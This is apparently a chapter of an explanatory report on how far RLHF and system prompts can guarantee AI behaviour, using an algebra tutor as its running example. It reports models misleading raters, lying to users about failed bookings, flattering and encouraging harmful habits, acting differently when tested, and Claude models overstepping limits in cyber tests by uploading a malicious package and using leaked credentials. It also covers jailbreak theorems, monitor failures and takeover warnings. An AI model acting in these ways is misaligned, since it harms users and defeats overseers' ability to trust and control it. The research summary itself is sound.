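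Reviewing the draft worked best, cutting violations of rules about form by 81% to 99% across three models. It can catch a tutor that reasons correctly but then gives away the answer, which checking only the student's message can't do. Results on safety rules were less consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often approved its own refusals even though they quoted the secret phrase it was supposed to protect. An ordinary software filter would enforce that kind of rule better.

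In OpenAI's experiments, adding checks helped less when the model already obeyed well. Reminders and rewriting helped the original GPT-5 Mini with little loss of ability. On the version trained with IH-Challenge, such measures brought smaller gains and a greater loss of ability, and some made the model both less obedient and less capable. Kariyappa and Suh used long conversations that left more violations to fix, which may explain why their results were more encouraging. An operator would therefore have to test each check on the tutor's own prompt, with lessons as long as students' real ones.

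## What would count as a guarantee

Suppose a school asks the operator to guarantee that the algebra tutor will behave well. The operator could be promising any of four things, and good evidence for one may be weak evidence for another.

| Claim | What it would mean for the tutor | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour on average over familiar inputs | In ordinary lessons, it rarely gives away answers or confirms wrong ones | Tests on a fair sample of real lessons |
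| Good behaviour on every input | No student can get the answer out of it, whatever they type | A proof, or a mechanism that blocks the answer |
| Good behaviour after further training | It stays that way when someone updates the weights | New tests after each update, or a limit on what an update can change |
| Good behaviour in matters the raters could not judge | Its explanations are right even where raters could not tell | A way of finding the truth that doesn't rely on raters' impressions |

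### Good behaviour on average

Both tools can support the claim about averages. If 3,000 lessons drawn at random from real use contain no failures, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the rate were 0.1% or more, a sample of this size would have less than a 5% chance of containing no failures, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. But a rate of 0.1% would still produce about 1,000 failures in a million lessons.

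The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. That assumption can fail if the pupils are new, the lessons are longer, or the model behaves differently when tested. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 work on simulated robots, said in a lecture in November 2026 that AI systems can become aware that someone is testing them. He added that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A sample of tests without failures is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary lessons.

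### Good behaviour on every input

Neither human feedback training nor a system prompt can reduce the probability of an unwanted answer to zero. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a behaviour rare but doesn't remove it, some input can bring it back.

The proof treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. For the tutor, the bad source is one that hands out answers. Let α be its share of the mixture at the start. As text *s* builds up in the context window, the balance shifts towards whichever source was more likely to produce that text:

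$$\text{odds of the bad source} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_{\text{bad}}(s)}{P_{\text{good}}(s)}$$

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 10,000, and each sentence of some input is ten times as likely to come from the bad source. After four sentences the odds are even, and after six they are 100 to 1 in favour of the bad source. If training had made the behaviour another 100 times rarer, the input would need only two more sentences to reach the same odds.

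A system prompt raises the odds of the good source, which is more likely to produce such text. But the theorem's bound on the input needed to overcome the prompt grows only in proportion to the prompt's length, so a longer prompt delays the failure without ruling it out. In an experiment with Llama 2 13B, a standard safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Best-of-N sampling helps even less, because the extra input needed to overcome it grows only with the logarithm of N.

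The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The bad source must stay bad in every context and remain distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets. Every sentence must also have a true score for good or bad behavior. Wolf and colleagues could not separate a real model into two such sources, so their experiments used a specially trained model in place of the bad one.

Developers have several replies. The theorem shows that a harmful input exists, but not how often ordinary users will meet one, so it is compatible with the very low failure rates in OpenAI's tests. The input also has to fit in the context window, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that limits on its length could in theory protect a well-trained model. A third reply is that a tiny probability of a bad answer doesn't prove that the model contains a coherent bad source that text can bring out. Finally, the theorem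 covers a model with fixed weights that people influence only through text, so it doesn't cover a filter on the output.

*Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, proving within its own framework that jailbreaks are inevitable. It also introduces a change to RLHF that made models more resistant to jailbreaks, so improvement is possible even if perfection isn't. *Jailbreak Paradox* (2024), a work in progress, argues that nobody can prevent every jailbreak unless alignment has a fixed definition, which is true of a rule like "Never print x = 1" but not of a goal like "Help the student learn".

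### Good behaviour after further training

Developers update their models, and some operators train them further on their own data. Whether good behaviour survives depends partly on how deeply the earlier training changed the model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their pretrained versions, token by token, on harmful requests, and found that they differed mostly in the first few tokens of the answer.

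Forcing the pretrained Llama 2 7B to begin its answers with words of refusal cut its rate of harmful answers from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its measured effect by teaching a model how to start a refusal.

RLHF encourages this shortcut because it scores only answers the model itself writes. Once nearly all the model's answers to harmful requests open with a refusal, few start badly, so training has little chance to reward the model for recovering. Later training can then weaken the refusals by shifting a few tokens, even if the new data are harmless.

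Qi and colleagues deepened the protection by training models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made the models more robust. They also reduced the damage from later training by limiting how much that training could change the first few tokens. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) has the model write an assessment of the request and a decision before it answers, which spreads the effect of safety training over the assessment. But the paper still describes safety training in current models as shallow. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) found that training on harmless data could still undo refusals in 16 open and closed models.

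Updating the model doesn't change the wording of the system prompt, but it can change how the tutor responds to it, because the tendency to follow the prompt is in the weights. A school that wants this kind of guarantee needs the operator to repeat its tests whenever the model changes.

### From approval to good behaviour

Developers often argue that if raters approve of a model's answers, the model behaves well. This argument needs at least five premises.

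1. Raters can tell good answers from bad ones.
2. Their choices record what matters about the difference.
3. The reward model predicts those choices, even for kinds of answer that nobody rated.
4. Training raises the reward by improving the answers, and not by exploiting mistakes in the reward.
5. The model behaves in use as it did in training and testing.

Reward models' errors and overoptimisation cast doubt on the third and fourth premises. Wang and colleagues describe a case that affects both, in which a flawed evaluator can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score, and training then doesn't favour the valid one. The fifth premise fails if models can recognise tests. Even if all three held, the argument would still depend on raters being able to judge the answers.

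*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether approval tracks correctness on tasks with known answers. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

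The researchers used PPO to train models with 7 billion weights. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which roughly matched how people in a pilot study had checked code.

They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs, using 250 questions for each task. The evaluators had three minutes per answer and ten per program, were paid more for correct judgements, and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

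| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance.

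The trained reading model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' quick checks. In one example, its program passed 27% of the full tests and the original model's program passed 58%, but the evaluator's checks caught only the original model's mistake.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain these results. The effect also wasn't due to a few gullible evaluators, since between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the models were trained on human feedback.

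The models were small and are now old, and the evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of about 3,700 words, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read. With more time, they might have caught more mistakes. But paid raters and chatbot users are often in a hurry too, and a student learning algebra is less able than either to notice a plausible mistake. The experiment shows that standard RLHF can raise approval without improving answers, even when nobody intends it to mislead.

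It also gives a reason to be cautious about automated lie detectors. One method, which looks for signs of falsehood in a model's activations, had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the models in this study.

### What comparisons leave out

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that training can end far from the best achievable policy even with unlimited comparisons and raters who never make a mistake. This is because a comparison records which answer is better but not by how much.

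Suppose the tutor has three strategies for three equally common kinds of question. It can't tell the kinds apart, so it has to use one strategy for all of them. The numbers measure how much good each strategy does.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick solution | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Careful solution with checks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Diagram | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

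The careful solution does the most good overall, although it never ranks first. Standard RLHF has the same effect as an election in which each question counts as one voter, and a candidate gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. The quick solution wins with four points, while the careful one gets three and the diagram two.

If the careful solution's values were instead 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, every comparison would come out the same, but its total would drop to 1.1 and the quick solution really would be the best. An algorithm that receives only the comparisons can't distinguish these two situations, so whichever strategy it chooses will be wrong in at least one of them.

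Zhao and colleagues extend this to any pretrained model and any training algorithm. If the model has *m* strategies, and possible questions vastly outnumber both the strategies and the distinctions the model can draw between questions, then for some measure of quality the best achievable policy is better than the trained one by a factor of at least order √*m*. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show how often real training comes close to it.

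One objection is that real raters are inconsistent and their inconsistency carries information, but this depends on the Bradley-Terry formula being right. Under that formula, the split between raters gives the size of the gap between two answers' values, so enough noisy choices provide information that perfect choices would not. Suppose raters instead choose each answer in proportion to its value. They then split 75–25 between answers worth 0.9 and 0.3, and also between answers worth 0.09 and 0.03. Their choices no longer show which question has more at stake, and the worst case grows to the order of *m*.

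A more practical remedy is to ask raters for some scores as well as comparisons, for example by having them flag especially bad answers. An earlier theorem shows that a small number of scores, growing only with the square of the logarithm of *m*, can keep the loss within a constant factor. The scores have to reflect real quality, so this remedy still depends on what raters can judge.

Zhao and colleagues think the problem is most serious for careful reasoning, which is often unnecessary on any one question but valuable across many. They had Gemini 2.0 Pro compare pairs of correct answers to 50 reasoning questions. In most pairs it chose the direct answer over one that reconsidered earlier steps. An AI rater's choices only roughly indicate what people would choose, but a developer who trained a model on such ratings could train it to stop checking its work.

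### When the prompt is false

System prompts contain statements as well as instructions. A model can obey an instruction such as "Don't give the answer", but a statement such as "You have no access to the gradebook" is true only if someone has blocked the access.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model's task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the model could reach the open internet. In its July report on the first three incidents, Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests.

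In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of those systems leaked to enter a real security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real.

The false statement doesn't fully explain this. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and withdrew its earlier, more confident claim about what Claude had believed.

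Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. The instructions had not specified which systems were off limits, and the model attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorisation. A more complete prompt might well have helped, but it could not have disconnected the network.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated a risk of misbehaviour this severe. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always wrote first that the environment was a simulation, which was correct this time, so the result is uncertain evidence of how they would act on real systems.

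### Christiano's warning and more hopeful views

Christiano's lectures in Toronto in November 2026 went well beyond doubts about testing. He and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports their argument that training gives models an incentive to score highly rather than to help people, and that more complex models are learning to game the grading.

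Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems would be in charge and people could not stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him putting the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk for the next year alone closer to 10% than to 1%. He had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, writing at the time that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the danger enough (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

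Some of the warning's claims have more support than others. Wen and colleagues provide good evidence that training on approval can produce answers that win approval without being right. Their small models didn't need a goal of getting approval for this to happen. A takeover would require models to pursue something people don't want, and to do so in new situations with enough skill to defeat efforts to stop them.

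The recent incidents are some evidence of the danger. Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code, hid what it had done, and used a fake persona to pressure the software's maintainer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately provided internet access. In its own four incidents, which were separate from this test, Anthropic found no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. Christiano's three-year estimate also depends on how fast AI improves, which evidence about RLHF can't settle.

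Others are more hopeful, at least about the present. The forum post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" but expresses serious worry about future ones. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told the podcast host Tom Reed in June 2026 that the leading companies' combined plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking (gaming the reward) to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

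These views conflict less than they seem to. Good behaviour in today's models is evidence of how they handle familiar inputs, while Christiano is concerned about models whose work people can no longer judge.

### What outside checks add

Some guarantees come from outside the model, though most are narrow. An output filter blocks its forbidden text on every input and after every update to the weights. Disconnecting a test machine from the internet makes the statement "you have no internet access" true, and Anthropic believes this would have prevented its four incidents. A program that checks the tutor's algebra gives a guarantee even when raters would miss a mistake.

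Monitors cover a wider range of behaviour but can make mistakes. Anthropic tested several on records of its incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and a filter for cyberattacks would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. Another monitor, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the environment as simulated on the basis of that reasoning.

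Adding monitors helps most when they fail in different cases. Two monitors that each miss 10% of failures will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they both miss the same cases. A monitor that checks network traffic is less likely to share the model's mistakes than one that reads the model's explanations. *Jailbreak Paradox* argues that a weaker model can't consistently detect whether a stronger one has been jailbroken, which is another reason to give monitors evidence that the model can't rewrite.

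Outside investigators can also find what a developer has missed. Anthropic agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had found three incidents. While preparing material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed.

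## Helpfulness as developers define it and users' long-term interests

A rater usually judges an answer within minutes of reading it. But students don't know whether algebra tutoring helped until they take the exam, and advice about a job or a marriage may take years to prove good or bad. Raters who catch every algebra mistake can therefore still train a model to give answers that people later regret relying on.

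### Approval, preference and interest

Suppose a cook plans to leave a steady job and put £40,000 of savings into a café. He describes the plan to a chatbot and asks for brutal honesty, though he hopes to hear that it's brilliant. Whether a reply counts as helping him depends on which of four things the chatbot serves.

| | What it is | What it favours here | How a developer could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
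| Momentary approval | How he feels about the answer as he reads it | Praise for the plan | A thumbs-up button |
| Stated preference | What he asked for | A blunt list of faults | His message |
| Informed preference | What he would choose if he knew the relevant facts | Opening the café on a different lease, because this one makes him liable for five years' rent | Show him the facts or the results, then ask |
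| Long-term interest | What is good for him over time | Keeping the job until his children are older, because he underrates what the hours would cost him | Follow his life for years, and then argue about it |

For most requests, the four match. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg wants the correct answer, will approve of it, and benefits from it. The four differ more often when people want advice, comfort or the answers to their homework.

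The last two are the hardest to separate. On one philosophical view, a person's good is what that person would want if fully informed, so the café on better terms is in the cook's interest. On another, health and time with one's children are good for people whether or not they would choose them. A developer who trains a model to serve long-term interests has to choose between these views, at least implicitly, and the cook may disagree with the choice.

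Thumbs-up ratings measure the user's approval, which is the first row of the table. Paid comparisons measure something similar, but the approval comes from a rater instead of the user who would sign the lease.

### How developers write down "helpful"

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless", and the phrase became the field's usual shorthand. They defined a helpful assistant roughly as one that attempts the task, does it efficiently, asks for missing details, and redirects requests that rest on a misunderstanding. When Anthropic collected ratings the following year, it mostly let crowd workers interpret the words themselves, and it did not tell them to look for dependence on the assistant.

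The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is much more explicit. Anthropic wants Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. The constitution treats dependence on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply provide it, but it's different if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and also help them find other support.

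By that test, the algebra student's reliance on a tutor for answers is probably the wrong kind, since enrolling in a course at least implies a wish to learn, though many students enrol because they have to.

In an earlier account of its Model Spec, OpenAI said its models should help users make their own best decisions, as a "high-integrity human assistant" would, without steering them to suit an agenda. Two of the five values in the October 2026 version extend this. As Newsroom America summarises them, facilitating human agency means making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care means considering the situation of everyone affected by a model's work, following social and professional norms, and being dependable. The first value is directly relevant to dependence, because an assistant can satisfy every request and still leave someone less able to manage alone.

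In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the revision also criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" because it fails where people most need it, in cases they did not fully anticipate. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI treated older language about kindness and loving humanity as only a matter of style and dropped it.

These documents set a standard closer to the lower half of the table, but they change a model only after someone turns them into examples, ratings or rubrics. That is difficult when a single conversation doesn't show how the user's life went afterwards. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI was exploring new training methods to help its models learn the new version of its model guidelines.

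### Ratings given after the consequences

One such method is to delay the rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, start from the observation that someone who rates advice straight away has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself shapes the prediction. Let *s* be the true state of the world, such as what a television can really do, and let *U*(*s*) be how well the user's decision turns out in that state. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating measure

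$$V_{\text{before}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{after}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

Here *b* is what the user believes after the conversation, and *P* is an estimate of the world that doesn't depend on what the model said. A model can raise the first value by giving better advice or by making *b* more optimistic, but it can raise the second only by giving better advice.

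In the main experiment, a chatbot advised shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. A purchase that failed the shopper's requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television and the shop has none. If the chatbot is honest, the shopper buys nothing and the score is 0. If it falsely claims that one model is 8K and the shopper is 90% confident that this is true, the shopper expects a score of 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, but buying the television actually scores −1. The lie therefore earns a good rating only if the shopper rates the chatbot before the television arrives.

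Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models both ways, using 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger Llama model played the shoppers, simulated what happened to them and gave the ratings. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the real score fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim features that products lacked. When the simulated shoppers learned the outcome before rating, satisfaction and the real score rose together. The same difference appeared when the chatbots recommended restaurants and university courses.

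The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
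| Real score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Most developers can see only the result in the first row, where the worse chatbot does slightly better. On average, people would have scored better by buying nothing than by taking that chatbot's advice.

The simulated outcomes don't have to be accurate for the method to remove the incentive to deceive. If the simulator is wrong about televisions, its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying. Bad simulations can still teach it to give bad advice. Shopping is also easy to simulate, because one hidden fact determines whether the purchase was a mistake. Simulating five years of a café would mean guessing at the rent, the sales and the cook's personal life, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect need something more elaborate.

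Even a perfect version would mainly measure informed preference. A shopper who learns that a television is not 8K is better informed, but still doesn't know whether a large television was good to have in the house.

### Training on the user's own feedback

Using paid raters offers one protection, because the model has no information about them. When users rate their own conversations, the model often has several paragraphs of information about the person giving the rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model might learn from this.

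Researchers took a safety-trained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and trained it further on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. In one setting, the model tried to book travel for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In a therapy-like setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to give it. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

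Most real people seeking help would not reward a model for encouraging their harmful habits, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users do so. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. Treating the two groups differently earns more reward. If sensible advice earns a thumbs-up from 98 users in 100 and encouraging harmful habits earns one from the other two, a model that gives everyone sensible advice gets 98, while a model that can tell the groups apart gets 100. The gain is small, but the reward doesn't penalize the behavior that produces it.

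Average scores hide this kind of harm. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and any difference disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training mix, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about completed bookings but started talking users out of their trips.

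This evidence is limited because the users were simulated. The researchers designed some of them to be susceptible, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. Nobody has measured what share of real users would reward encouragement to take drugs, or how easily a model could identify them from their messages. But a few such users are enough to produce the result. The result is also a reason to worry about combining training on thumbs-up ratings with memory features that give a model information about who it is talking to.

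### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides evidence from real people about a broader kind of sycophancy than agreement with a false claim. For example, a chatbot that replies "You did what's right for you" to someone who fears having done wrong flatters them even though it contradicts what they said.

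The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than people who had answered the same questions. The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had decided that the poster had. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a large set of harmful actions, including forging a supervisor's signature.

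Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such answers affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, those with the endorsing chatbot were about one point more convinced that they were right, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger when people imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one.

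People nevertheless rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted their source more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Many called it "objective" or "fair". Telling people that an AI had written the answer made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence.

The experiments compared only a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved, so they can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers tried neutral answers but found that people often took them as approval. It also isn't clear that every participant should have apologised. In an earlier preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained that they had steered the live discussions towards ambiguous quarrels, so some of those participants may have been in the right. The experiments do show that one conversation can shift someone's view of a quarrel towards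 the side the chatbot takes, and that people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

### When warmth changes the content

Cheng and colleagues also varied tone, and found that a friendly, human-sounding answer affected people's judgement of the quarrel no differently from a flat one with the same message. Developers might therefore be able to make a model as warm as they like if its advice stays sound, but training for warmth may change the advice.

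Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They trained models on answers that another model had rewritten to sound caring. They instructed the rewriting model to use empathy, reassurance, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, and to "preserve all factual details". Even so, the resulting models were less accurate than the originals and more likely to go along with a user's false belief.

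The facts in the examples had not changed, so the models must have generalised from their tone. One possible reason is that in the models' original training text, people who are being kind often soften the truth. A developer could cause the same problem by giving raters two equally accurate answers and training on their preference for the kinder one, and checking the training data for errors would not reveal it.

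### A month of use, and a week of conversations

Studying how daily conversations with a model affect people requires following them over time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers assigned participants to text or voice versions and to different kinds of conversation, and measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

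People who used the chatbot most each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and see less of other people. The trial did not assign people to heavy or light use, so this is a correlation. Lonely people may turn to chatbots more, chatbots may make people lonelier, or both. The researchers expected effects to vary with a person's character and reasons for using the chatbot, so any single conclusion about chatbots and loneliness is doubtful. The trial also lasted only four weeks, which is a short time for friendships to change.

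*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordinary use by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, covers far more people in much less depth. The researchers had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without people reading them, to look for three ways a chatbot can weaken someone's control over their own life. It can distort what the person believes, make moral judgements on their behalf, or take over actions that ought to express their values.

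Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs made up 0.076% of the total, or about one in 1,300. The researchers calculate that this rate would produce 76,000 such conversations at 100 million conversations a day. The other two kinds of severe case were rarer. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's elaborate theory of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote a user's romantic messages over dozens of exchanges, including the emojis, and said how many hours to wait before sending them. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software development.

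These figures mostly count conversations that risked harm. Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and often to have acted on it. In 0.018%, the user had taken a step that did not reflect their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, writing "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice ended badly. The classifier also introduces error. Its severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

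In a separate set of conversations in which users had pressed a feedback button, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, honest and harmless also sometimes favoured the more disempowering of two answers. So neither user ratings nor the preference model reliably steers a model away from this behaviour. The thumbs-up data are consistent with both explanations that Sharma, McCain and colleagues offer. Short-term ratings may miss what people would care about later, or many people may really want to hand over their decisions.

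Their definition counts losing a skill as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. It excludes, for example, people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. It might also exclude the algebra student who never learns to solve two equations, although that loss matters to the student. Whether algebra is more like star navigation or reading is a question about education, and different helpfulness targets imply different answers.

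### Who gains from approval

Commercial incentives favour the entries at the top of the table. Williams and colleagues point out that user feedback is free for developers to collect, while paid ratings are expensive, and that satisfied users stay on the platform. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to curb flattery if it brings people back. They doubt that the market will correct the problem, so they call for behavioural audits before release.

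The strength of the incentive depends on who pays and when. A subscriber who sends fewer messages uses less computing and pays the same fee, so a company funded by subscriptions has no direct reason to prolong a conversation. It does have a reason to make subscribers feel at the end of the month that they can't do without the product. A company funded by advertising benefits from longer conversations because each additional message is another chance to show an advert, and advertisers will also pay to influence the answers. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT, it promised that they would not affect the answers and said that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Both commitments conflict with the advertising incentive, and users have no easy way to check them.

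Retailers have mixed motives. As far as Liang and colleagues know, shopping assistants such as Amazon's Rufus learn from customers' ratings at the end of the chat. But a retailer that accepts returns would lose money on the chatbot that 64% of people regretted trusting, so it has a financial reason to wait for the later rating. This incentive is weakest where the harm comes late and falls on someone else, as with the cook's £40,000, which a chatbot company does not refund.

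Operators add their own interests through the system prompt. A bank could tell its assistant to recommend the bank's own savings account first, and because the operator outranks the user, a well-trained model will generally comply. A customer may give the answer a thumbs-up without knowing that another bank offers a better rate. Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows operators to restrict or adjust what Claude does for users, but not to turn it against users' basic interests. For instance, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. Under these rules, the bank can probably have Claude promote its account, but it cannot have Claude lie about the interest rate.

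The algebra tutor shows how hard such conflicts can be to detect. Suppose the school pays according to how many minutes pupils spend on the tutor. The operator could add the line "End every reply with a question". Both good Socratic tutors and products designed to hold attention do this. Sessions would get longer whether or not the questions helped pupils learn, and ratings might rise too. The school would learn more by having pupils solve two equations without the tutor.

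### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

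OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. Age-specific protections would not help an adult whose delusion a chatbot confirms. In Anthropic's data, about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, whatever the person's age.

These are allegations, and the studies above can't prove or refute them. A finding that most conversations are harmless is little evidence about a particular death, as is an experiment on quarrels about a suicide. The central charge also concerns what OpenAI told the public, so a court could decide that the company had overstated its product's safety without ruling on whether a chatbot should put a user's interests ahead of their wishes. Even so, the suits change the incentives described above, because they attach a financial cost to harms that never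 appear in a satisfaction score.

### The charge of paternalism

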